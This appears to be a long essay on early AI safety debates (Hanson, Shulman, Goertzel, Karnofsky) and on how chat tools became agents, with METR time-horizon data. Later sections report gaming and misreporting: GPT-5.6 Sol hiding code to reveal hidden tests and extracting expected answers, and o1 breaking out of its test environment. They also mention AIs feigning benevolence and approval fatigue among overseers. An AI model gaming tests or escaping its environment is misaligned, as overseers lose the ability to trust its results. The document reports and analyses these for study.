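Robin Hanson argued for law in *Prefer Law to Values*, which he wrote in 2009 after a workshop where some two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asked his readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look first for a place that wanted their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept robbery and violence in check, rather than survey what the inhabitants valued. Someone choosing a country to retire to would worry less about whether their skills were wanted, but just as much about robbery.

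Hanson argued that while robots are about as capable as people, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding, because both sides then gain from trade. Once robots are vastly more capable, people would be like pensioners in a foreign country, with little to sell. Their savings should still buy a comfortable life in such a rich economy if the robots respect property. Robots' values would matter a little, since people might not want them crowding the same hiking trails. But he saw little reason to care what robots want if they get it by trading.

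Hanson's condition was that the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people. The LessWrong essay *might law save us from uncaring ai* explains why that might protect the weaker party. It treats law as a commitment by the members of a very large group to side with the victim whenever some of them try to dominate others. A plunderer who wants to break that commitment has to win over a majority, measured by power, at about the same time, and anyone he approaches may report him.

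Success would be dangerous too. Suppose that robbing humans would bring each robot a gain G. By showing that a majority can turn on a minority, the robbery also adds a probability p that the robot will later find itself in a minority and lose L. The robbery pays only if

G > p × L.

If a robot could lose a thousand times more than it would gain, an added one-in-a-thousand risk of that loss cancels the gain.

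None of this requires robots to care about people, but it does require that no single AI be more powerful than everyone else combined, because such an AI would be a majority by itself. A few very powerful AIs could also conspire more easily than millions of equally powerful ones. A sharp line between humans and robots would be dangerous too, because each robot could guess which side the others would take without asking. Robbing humans would also look like a special case instead of a precedent, which would lower p. The essay recommends a mix of different robots and human-robot combinations under one set of laws. Peter Salib makes a related argument in AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast episode, for letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue.

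It is hard to know how much of today's peace comes from law and how much from compassion, which robots may lack. The essay looks at people whom many others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and members of hated minorities. Its guess, which it says is not based on extensive research, is that they still do better than they would without law. Readers of Hanson's blog found the historical record less reassuring, and one noted that humans would only have to be exterminated once.

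A practical advantage of law over values is that outsiders can check whether someone is keeping a rule. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* compares AIs with companies. Finding out whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks is hard, and finding out whether its policy on breaks was the best one by some agreed set of values is practically impossible. An AI's programmer may be satisfied that its values are good, but everyone else has to trust the programmer. The essay concedes that values are probably the thing to work on if the first AI will control everything almost at once. Hanson's case for law therefore depends on rejecting the institute's step 4 and also its step 3, in which one system gains overwhelming power.

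### Contracts with the future

The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that an AI, and every system it went on to create, would always have certain benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson instead proposed strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations would save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. If such contracts had long been an ordinary part of the law, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of unravelling the other contracts that held their society together. Hanson accepted that this might not work in every scenario, but he thought it far easier and safer than the strict controls people would need even to attempt Chalmers's proof.

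A commenter replied that property is only a convention, and imagined 100 trillion AIs sharing the Earth with 10 billion humans. Oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, so the AIs vote to remove it from the atmosphere. They pay for the oxygen of everyone alive at the time, but anybody born later must buy it at the market price. Alternatively, the AIs allow hyperinflation, which wipes out human savings and leaves people to live on whatever their labour is worth.

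This is the lawyer's point about legislators, with machines as the voters, and it is the most serious problem for Hanson. The AIs in the story keep every contract, so the fear of lawlessness that is supposed to restrain them never arises. *might law save us from uncaring ai* avoids the problem by defining a statute that permits theft from one group as a breach of the law, but no existing legal system reliably prevents such statutes. Fear of becoming the next victim deters AIs only from setting precedents that someone could later use against them, and a charge for oxygen is no threat to machines because they don't breathe.

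### What would prove each of them right

Szabo's argument holds only if computers in everyday use can withstand skilled attackers for years and the cleverest attackers do no better than the rest. He claimed that intelligence would stop mattering, so AI systems that look for software flaws are a natural test of that claim.

Dai's point about economics holds up if attackers keep breaking in however much defenders spend. Evidence for his point about goals would be an AI getting its way by talking a person or another machine into helping, even though the software did exactly what its designers intended.

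Hanson's proposal could be confirmed only by observing AIs that have different values from ours and enough power to take people's property, but leave it alone because they rely on the same courts to deal with one another. While people can still shut AIs down, the AIs may obey only because they are weak. The proposal could therefore be confirmed only after people had lost the ability to change plans.

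## The case for emulating brains first, and the case for experiment

Hanson's hope that robots will obey the same laws as people is easier to believe if the robots used to be people. He had made the argument in that form in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), fifteen years before *Prefer Law to Values*. He asked why short people don't rise up one night and kill all the tall ones. He answered that they would fear that blond people might be killed the following week, and that some of their best friends are tall. He expected people copied into computers to hold back for the same reasons, as long as they lived and worked among everyone else, and he warned against banishing them or treating them as property.

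Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. Its supporters hoped to get an AI with human values without anyone having to write those values down. Other critics of the institute hoped to avoid the same task by experiment. They would build simple AI systems, watch how those systems behaved, and work out a theory of safety from the results.

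### Copying a brain without understanding it

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) drew on a workshop held in Oxford the year before. It divided emulation into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running the model on a big enough computer.

Scanning would destroy the brain, since technicians would fix it chemically, slice it, and photograph the slices under electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and most workshop participants thought the images would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

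Translation means tracing every cell from slice to slice, finding the synapses where one neuron signals to another, and estimating how each part responds to its inputs. An electron microscope shows shape well but little of the chemistry, so nobody knew how much of a neuron's behaviour could be inferred from the images. The roundworm *C. elegans* was a discouraging case because biologists had published a complete map of its 302 neurons in 1986 but still lacked detailed measurements of their electrical behaviour in 2008.

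The computing power depends on how much detail the model needs. One plausible level divides the neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments and calculates the voltages and currents in each:

10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations × 10⁴ steps a second = 10²² operations a second.

If supercomputers kept getting cheaper at the recent rate, $1 million would buy that much power in 2033. At the slower rate for ordinary computers, it would take until 2068. A $1 billion project could start in roughly 2022 or 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if this level of detail is enough. Including the chemicals inside each cell would take a thousand times as much computing power and delay the $1 million dates to 2044 and 2087.

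All of this assumes a scale below which the details stop mattering, just as a programmer can ignore the individual electrons in a computer. If the brain has no such scale, emulation is infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom were open about this. They had borrowed Szabo's rule that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would check them. Clow (2010), in *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap*, called the result serious and reasonably well informed, but stressed the word "speculative". Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, later found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

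### What a copied person would bring

Sandberg and Bostrom gave scientific, economic, personal and philosophical reasons for studying emulation, but they did not list protection from unfriendly AI. The safety argument starts from step 5 of the institute's case, which is that an AI will lack human values unless somebody specifies them. An emulation would have those values because the person it was copied from had them.

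Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding what values are or where the brain stores them. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulator would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes over time, but little insight into how the whole brain produces intelligence. Hanson compared this to moving a program onto a new kind of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing how the program works.

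Not knowing why a brain is intelligent might even help, because researchers wouldn't know how to make it much more intelligent, and step 3 of the institute's case requires an AI that keeps improving its own design. But an emulation could still copy itself and run faster on faster hardware, so the intelligence explosion might only be slowed, not prevented.

An emulation with human values could still be dangerous, as plenty of people have been. Copying errors could also matter. Hanson expected the early, nearly good enough models to go mad or attempt suicide, for instance because the programmers had got the hormonal control of emotions wrong. Emulation therefore replaces the problem of specifying values with the problem of choosing a person and checking the copy. That is an improvement, since people have some practice at judging one another and none at writing utility functions for a superintelligence.

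### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson was mainly interested in what emulations would do to the economy. After nine years in AI research, he had the impression that designing intelligence from scratch might be among the hardest tasks people ever face. If so, computers as powerful as the brain could arrive well before anyone knew how to program them to think. Until someone worked that out, emulations would be the only software able to do most human jobs, and making one would be very profitable.

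His example was a contract lawyer. Suppose she has uploaded and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. Let *w* be the yearly wage for her kind of work, *c* the yearly cost of running the copy (including repayments on the loan that bought its hardware), and *m* the least that the copy would need to have left over for its life to be worth living. She can reasonably agree to another copy as long as

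w > c + m.

Each new copy competes with all the others and lowers the wage *w*, so the copying continues until *w* is about equal to *c* + *m*. A few lawyers who reason this way are enough to bring the wage down to that level. Anyone, human or emulated, who wants to earn more has to find different work.

Wages would fall, but total wealth would rise. Hanson thought that people who owned shares, land or a stake in the loans could stop working and still grow richer. In 1994 he advised people to diversify. If governments felt they had to act, he wanted them to tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than impose a ban, because a ban would only delay the change while hardware improved, making it more sudden.

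The same process would select for values. Soon most of the population would descend from the few uploads with the lowest *m*, who value life even when it is hard. Copies made for a risky venture would cease to exist when their money ran out, and Hanson expected the successful lineages to mind this no more than being too drunk to remember a party. These lineages would rarely have children, because raising a child costs a lot and a trained adult can be copied at once.

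Hanson described all this calmly, but it is a problem for the safety argument. An emulation starts with a particular person's values, and competition then determines whose values survive. After enough rounds of copying, the remaining emulations might have nothing human about them except their ancestry.

Hanson kept working on the subject and in 2016 published *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of emulations. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quoted the economist Bryan Caplan, who said that he usually reacts to Hanson's research by thinking it impossible and then thinks about it for years.

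### Superorganisms

Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the institute, took the selection argument further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He predicted "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Their advantage comes from deletion. An employer saves an emulation when it is rested and alert. For each short job, the employer starts a copy from that state, lets it work for perhaps an hour, then deletes it and gives its computing power to the next copy, so no copy gets tired or bored. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on suitably short tasks. The employer could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the one that learned best, and delete the rest.

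An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape this arrangement, while a member of a superorganism would consent to it. Once competition had lowered wages to the cost of renting hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers.

Consent to deletion may be more common than one would expect. In a survey Shulman cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who holds this view might regard deletion as the loss of an afternoon's memories.

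Shulman doubted that a national ban on the practice would last. Drawing on Hanson's work on growth, he thought an emulation economy might double every few weeks. Doubling every four weeks means 13 doublings in a year, or growth of about 8,000-fold, so a country that accepted a much slower rate could be militarily irrelevant within months. War would also favour superorganisms. If retaliation would kill 90% of the aggressor's population, a society of self-interested individuals has a strong reason not to attack, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies once it had built new hardware.

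More hopefully, copies with the same tested loyalties could staff an inspectorate that neither of two hostile states could corrupt, and enforce a treaty that would otherwise be worthless, though they could also staff the police force of a permanent dictatorship. Shulman advised selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations carefully so that their successors would stay closer to human values. That makes emulation a good starting point, but someone would have to protect it, and it is hard to see who would while the economy doubled every month.

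Hanson was not persuaded that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he treated Shulman's paper as a supporting argument for the institute's belief that one would. Shulman's reasoning about copies applies to more than brain emulations. For an Oxford seminar in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he made the same argument about any intelligent software that people can copy cheaply.

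### Half a brain

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that research into brain emulation could teach people enough about how brains work to build an AI on a few of the same principles, long before a full emulation was ready. He called this neuromorphic AI. It would have some of a person's abilities without the person's values, and its builders might understand it less well than an AI designed from first principles.

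Six years earlier, he and Sandberg had listed the use of partial results in AI among the reasons for doing the research, and had listed AI as a technology that might overtake emulation. This doubt seems the hardest of the early ones to answer, because it depends only on scientists using half-finished work, as most do, and not on a forecast about societies of copies.

Even if emulation succeeded, emulated scientists could go on to invent AI of the ordinary, designed kind. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon described emulation as "not a stable resting point" but a stage that might help people build safe AI. In his 1994 essay, Hanson sketched tiny uploads living about 260 times faster than ordinary people. At that speed, a team of safety researchers would get about 260 years of thinking out of one calendar year, but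 so would a rival team with no interest in safety. Emulation therefore gains time for safety work only if somebody controls who runs at that speed.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel thought people would learn about safe AI by building it. He led OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that the Singularity Institute had helped to fund in 2008, and had held the title of Director of Research at the institute. In the autumn of 2010, some of the institute's sympathisers told him that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was much the same as killing everyone. Goertzel (2010) replied at length in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

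The Scary Idea is the claim that progressing towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI might kill everyone, but he denied that anyone had shown this to be likely. He noted that Hanson, Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil did not accept the claim either.

He found no clear argument for it in print, so he put one together. It closely resembled the six steps that Karnofsky later listed, but added that human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might quickly drift into something that did not respect them.

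Goertzel found it plausible that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would rarely be friendly to people. He doubted that values were fragile, since human values have already changed a great deal and exist in many forms. He thought an intelligence explosion, or hard takeoff, was possible but very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion on how a takeoff would end and thought that forming one would require experiments with early systems.

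He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. A mathematical proof applies to a physical computer only if certain assumptions about physics hold, and physicists revise their theories. "Friendliness" is vague, and people know what they value mostly through practice and feeling, so proving that a system will always pursue goal *G* is of little use to someone who can't write down the right *G*. He also suspected that any intelligence running on affordable hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might allow a proof, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

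His alternative went as follows:

1. Build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers.
2. Study their ethics as well as their intelligence.
3. Work towards a theory of both, using the data.
4. Let humanity decide what to do next in the light of the theory, whether that means building a superhuman AI, pausing, or setting up an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology.

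This is how most sciences have grown, and Goertzel's best argument is that nobody can know which features of an AGI matter for safety before seeing one. The weakness is in the last item. Later in the same essay he wrote that the human race "is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". If so, pausing isn't really an option, and the experimenters might discover a serious danger that nobody acts on. He was more worried that "nasty people" would take the early systems and use them for destruction, but his programme offers little against that risk either, beyond the advice to protect against it.

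Goertzel thought delaying AGI would also harm people, because advanced AGI could cure diseases. He summed up his reply to the commenters by saying that anyone who held back beneficial AGI for speculative reasons was killing his grandmother. The two camps agreed on more than such language suggests. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a written exchange that Muehlhauser opened, begins with a list of shared beliefs, including that humanity is on a risky course.

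### Plans without feedback

Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion from his experience of judging charities, though he was much less enthusiastic about AGI. In the first of his 2012 objections, he supposed that the institute had built an AGI, written a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument. He thought that switching the machine on would still have a more than 90% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as an Unfriendly AI would bring.

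He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but he described three ways the plan might fail. The formal definition of safety might not capture what the programmers meant. It might capture their intent exactly, but that intent might turn out to be catastrophic. Or the values might be fine, but the AGI's picture of the world might contain a flaw that showed only after it had changed its surroundings a great deal. By the institute's own reasoning, a small error of any of these kinds could be fatal.

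His general rule was that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". A feedback loop here is any arrangement that lets planners discover their mistakes early and without much loss. He applied this rule to the institute itself, complaining that it had passed up chances to test its abilities on something outsiders could judge, such as a commercially useful invention.

Without feedback, it is also hard to tell whether early safety work is any good. In the conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn hoped for inventions such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if its behaviour left the expected range. He conceded that nobody could yet judge the value of such tools, because nobody knew how long it would be before people might need them. Karnofsky said that this was exactly his issue, and compared some of the institute's work to designing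 Facebook before the internet was in use.

Goertzel's toddlers and butlers would act on their own, whereas Karnofsky wanted people to test utility functions first with a tool that predicts their effects. Karnofsky's plan is safer, provided the tool's predictions are right in circumstances nobody has observed.

Karnofsky later moved some way from this position, saying in a note published by Open Philanthropy that his views on AI risk, and on how much weight to give feedback loops, had changed "fairly dramatically". The note was about assessing ideas and projects in general, so he may still have stood by his warning about switching on an untested machine, but he no longer treated a lack of feedback quite as he had when criticizing the institute.

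### One attempt

The institute answered that we can learn only from failures we survive. Aircraft became safe because engineers studied crashes, but if an early AGI takes off and gets out of control, nobody will be left to study what went wrong. Goertzel himself stated this objection fairly, saying that anyone who accepts the Scary Idea would find his artificial toddlers unacceptable because one of them might rewrite itself into something that destroys us all.

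Let *q* be the chance that a single experiment ends that way. The chance of getting through *n* of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If *q* is 1%, researchers have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 experiments. Trial and error takes many experiments, so *q* has to be tiny.

Goertzel replies that the chance of a takeoff is tiny for toddler-level AIs and video game characters because they are too weak, and that people would notice long before a system came close. This is convincing for weak systems, but it limits safe experiments to them, and people want to know how a strong system will behave. A weak system might also be pretending to be benevolent, as Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned.

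How much this matters depends on how much AI improves from one generation to the next. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, tests on one are decent evidence about the next, and researchers can correct their theory as they go. If AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in a week, researchers will have tested only harmless systems before they face a dangerous one. Goertzel expected gradual improvement and the institute feared a sudden jump, but in 2012 neither had much evidence.

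The premise that there will be no second attempt also counts against the institute's own plan. A Friendly AI would be a first attempt too, and Karnofsky complained that its builders would make it without any practice. The institute could answer that a proof, unlike a record of past tests, covers cases that have not come up yet. But it covers them only if its assumptions about the machine and the world are true, and people usually find false assumptions by building something and seeing what goes wrong.

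## Did systems built to answer stay that way?

Karnofsky's case for Tool AI assumed that programmers who could leave out the instruction to carry out an action would keep leaving it out, at least until they were very sure of the result. Nobody could check this assumption without building such a tool. ChatGPT was the first general-purpose tool that millions of people used, and within months some of them were adding instructions to carry out actions.

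### From suggestion to action

The LessWrong thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprinted Karnofsky's two instruction sets, one for a tool and one for an agent, for readers to debate. In both, the program calculates which action A would maximise a parameter P, given data D. The tool then summarises the result, while the agent executes A. Turning a chat assistant into an agent changes this scheme one part at a time.

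The developer first adds a few lines before the user's request, explaining that the model can request an action by writing, say, the word RUN followed by a command. If the user asks why a program keeps crashing, the model may then write a command to open the error log. At this stage the command is only text on a screen, so the system is still a tool. The tool Karnofsky proposed would also have shown the runner-up options and their scores, but a language model has no such list.

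Next, the developer adds the surrounding program, usually called a scaffold or harness, which passes whatever follows the word RUN to the computer. The change from "summarise" to "execute" happens entirely outside the model.

The scaffold then adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. If aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is what the computer returned, the data grow at every step:

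Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + aₜ + oₜ.

Karnofsky's tool worked from a fixed data set, D, though he allowed it a small, predetermined set of safe actions for collecting more data, such as sending queries to Google. A chat assistant that searches the web before answering therefore still counts as a tool by his definition, but one that can run any command does not. When a scaffold runs the model in a loop, the scaffold is the "master program" that Tallinn warned about in 2011.

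P is still missing, and later training supplies something like it. Developers apply reinforcement learning to thousands of long tasks inside the loop, with a reward of, say, 1 if a repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The training program adjusts the weights θ to increase the average reward,

J(θ) = Σ P(τ | θ) × R(τ),

where τ is the complete record of one attempt, P(τ | θ) is the chance that a model with those weights produces it, and R(τ) is its reward. This looks a lot like the expected-utility rule in the institute's argument, but the finished model runs without it and may do no more than repeat habits that scored well.

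Long tasks need this training because errors accumulate. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of such tasks (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will finish 82%. Real agents do better than this because they notice and repair some of their mistakes, but the same arithmetic is why a modest gain in reliability can make much longer tasks possible.

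A developer can undo most of this by deleting the scaffold, but the effects of training on long tasks stay in the weights even when the model is used only to answer questions again.

### One bug, three ways

A programmer might want only advice on why an online shop charges postage twice whenever a customer uses a discount code. She pastes the checkout code into a chat window and describes the problem. The assistant replies that two parts of the code add postage and suggests deleting a line. It can't act on the shop, so she has to delete the line herself, run the shop's automatic tests and, when one fails, paste the error message back into the chat.

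Suppose the model runs inside a scaffold that needs her approval for each command. She gets a request to search the files for "postage", then requests to open three of them, change a line and run the tests. Fixing the bug may take thirty requests. She can refuse any of them, but by the fifteenth harmless one she is probably not reading very carefully, and she may let the scaffold run commands that only open files without her approval. Gwern described a similar drift in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where he saw signs that pressure of work was turning the overseers of American military drones into rubber stamps.

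With full delegation she types two sentences, goes to lunch, and comes back to a finished repair.

| Mode | Who picks the next step | Who carries it out | What she can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The programmer, after reading the reply | The programmer | Every suggestion, before anything happens |
| Approval of each step | The model | The scaffold, once she agrees | Each command, though seldom the plan behind it |
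| Full delegation | The model | The scaffold | The finished repair |

The same weights could serve in all three modes, but each mode takes up her time differently. In the middle mode, thirty approvals at 20 seconds each take ten minutes, and she can't leave her desk while the requests come in. Writing the instructions and reading the finished repair might also take ten minutes, but she can do that whenever she likes and have five other repairs running meanwhile. People therefore have the most reason to abandon the middle mode, even though it sounds like a sensible compromise.

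When she delegates the work, she relies on the tests, and a model trained to pass tests may do so by cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found this when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had run in its standard scaffold. In the shop, the equivalent would be a repair that passes every test while customers still pay postage twice.

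### Who added the loop

People tried to turn language models into agents well before ChatGPT. One LessWrong commenter recalled that in June 2020 it took only a few weeks for somebody to connect OpenAI's GPT-3 to a command line and try to make it run by itself. In the spring of 2023, a free program called AutoGPT gave GPT-4 a goal and let it choose and carry out its own steps. AutoGPT was not very useful, but it showed that an amateur could turn the best tool available into an agent of sorts without changing its weights.

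During 2025 programmers began using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files and run programs on the user's behalf. By November 2026 the companies were selling agents for office work too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI designed for projects such as building a valuation workbook or drafting an investment memo. OpenAI advertised the model's score on a benchmark of multi-step assignments rather than the quality of its answers.

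The heaviest users may be the people who build these systems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Those are list prices, which OpenAI does not charge itself, so they show volume better than cost. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

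### Longer and longer tasks

The best-known evidence that agents have improved is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve of roughly this form:

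P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here, t is the time a person takes, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, METR (2026) gave an updated estimate of 320 minutes in January 2026. That is probably somewhat high, because in March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and began to warn on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test set had too few tasks that long.

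The 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on the January update, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was still 3.6 months.

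A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The people METR timed were also new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and someone who knew the code would often need much less time. A 50% success rate is also poor for anyone who wants to delegate. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which is about what METR's chart shows for Claude Mythos Preview. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be under ten minutes, but that figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them.

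The measurements are noisy as well. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein on the result for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." That model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

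Even with all this taken off, the direction is clear. No plausible correction turns several hours back into a few minutes.

### The same agents at work

Results from real jobs are much less impressive. OpenAI estimated that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Its estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for vague or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives figures 33 and 41 times as long.

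If agents complete nearly half of three-hour tasks but can't reach 80% success on tasks longer than 15 minutes, length is a poor guide to which tasks they will fail. The kind of task seems to matter more. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users.

METR's November update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and there is no automatic way to check whether a research idea is good.

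So the benchmark exaggerates how much of a job an employer can hand over today, but that doesn't mean people are choosing not to hand work over. Naam's figures come from companies whose researchers were already giving agents thousands of tasks.

### Scoring the 2012 prediction

In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, West (2023) presented Karnofsky's "default picture" claim alongside the replies from Yudkowsky and Gwern, and asked LessWrong readers whether anyone could now say who had been right. One reader credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing chat assistants so early, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning the assistants into agents as fast as they could.

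Others in the thread noticed something neither side had predicted, which was that getting a language model to do what its user intends seemed, with some caveats, about as hard as asking for it in plain English. In 2017 a MIRI researcher had illustrated the danger of agents with a machine that is told to fill a cauldron and takes the instruction far too literally. A commenter replied that a robot running on a language model would fill the cauldron without flooding the room, and would stop if asked. That supports Karnofsky's guess in 2011 that working out what a user wants would take only human-level understanding. It also weakens MIRI's reason for fearing agents, though another commenter pointed out that a language model can imitate a deceptive character as readily as an obliging one.

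At the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Gwern thought his rebuttal still stood, and cited military drones. Officials had promised that a person would always authorise an attack, but fully autonomous drones had apparently already killed people in Libya, and the Pentagon had weakened its promise. He also went further than he had in 2016, saying that agency was the default and hard to keep from "leaking into any system of interesting intelligence". He compared it to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any possible program, which engineers sometimes discover in systems that nobody meant to be programmable.

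His reason was GPT-3. Its makers had trained it only to predict human-written text, but much of that text shows someone pursuing a goal, so a good predictor learns to write what such a person would do next. Gwern also added a remark to his essay that the danger of a tool's internal planning had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3 could play an agent.

This is right about the ability, but the leak is doubtful. GPT-3 could write a plan for robbing a bank, but it couldn't act on the plan until somebody attached a program that carried out its commands. Developers deliberately built such a program into every agent product described above. Training on long tasks is a more plausible source of a leak. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be effective, and cites the time OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a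 broken test. But o1 already had a program that carried out its commands, and used it in a way its designers hadn't intended.

### How much is still a tool

The computer scientist Boaz Barak made the most interesting defence of the tool view in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). He compared a language model to a machine that makes a weak person stronger than a champion weightlifter but has no plans for the load. Almost any question can be phrased as a request to continue a document, so a good enough predictor can answer it without being an agent. Barak didn't claim that people would refrain from building agents, which can use the predictor's intelligence as a driver uses the forklift's strength.

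Barak based his argument on how training uses computing power. Predicting existing text gives a model feedback on every token. An agent may have to take hundreds of actions before it learns whether it succeeded, so nobody could train a very large model from scratch that way. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind a system like GPT-3.5 went into plain prediction, and that whatever made it a chatbot or an agent was a light adapter on top. Many agents with different aims could share one predictor, so he expected competing agents rather than a single dominant one.

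The estimate was reasonable for 2023 but is now out of date. *METR Time Horizons* expects the rapid growth in time horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computation. Training on that scale is not a light adapter. The share of computation is also the wrong measure for safety, because a small share of the training can determine how a system behaves.

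A simpler point in favour of tools is that hundreds of millions of people still use them, typing questions to chat assistants and reading the replies, much as Karnofsky imagined. For example, a reader of the computer scientist Cal Newport's blog told an assistant what he was having for lunch and asked it to find something healthier at the supermarket in the station. An agent would add very little there, since he has to go and eat the lunch himself. Tools and agents can both spread, and agents' success in programming hasn't made plain chat obsolete.

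Newport himself thought agents had disappointed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that the first ones might "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produced. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport answered that this had not happened. Programmers had good agents, he wrote, but other professions had nothing equivalent. OpenAI's general-purpose ChatGPT Agent had once spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a menu on a property website.

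Ten months later, some evidence still supported him. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long, realistic assignments in 11 fields. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report on the results, says the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them at an average cost of $51.41 each. Every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis thought that safety filters, which block some requests about subjects such as biology, had lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but such filters hardly explain the zeros in law.

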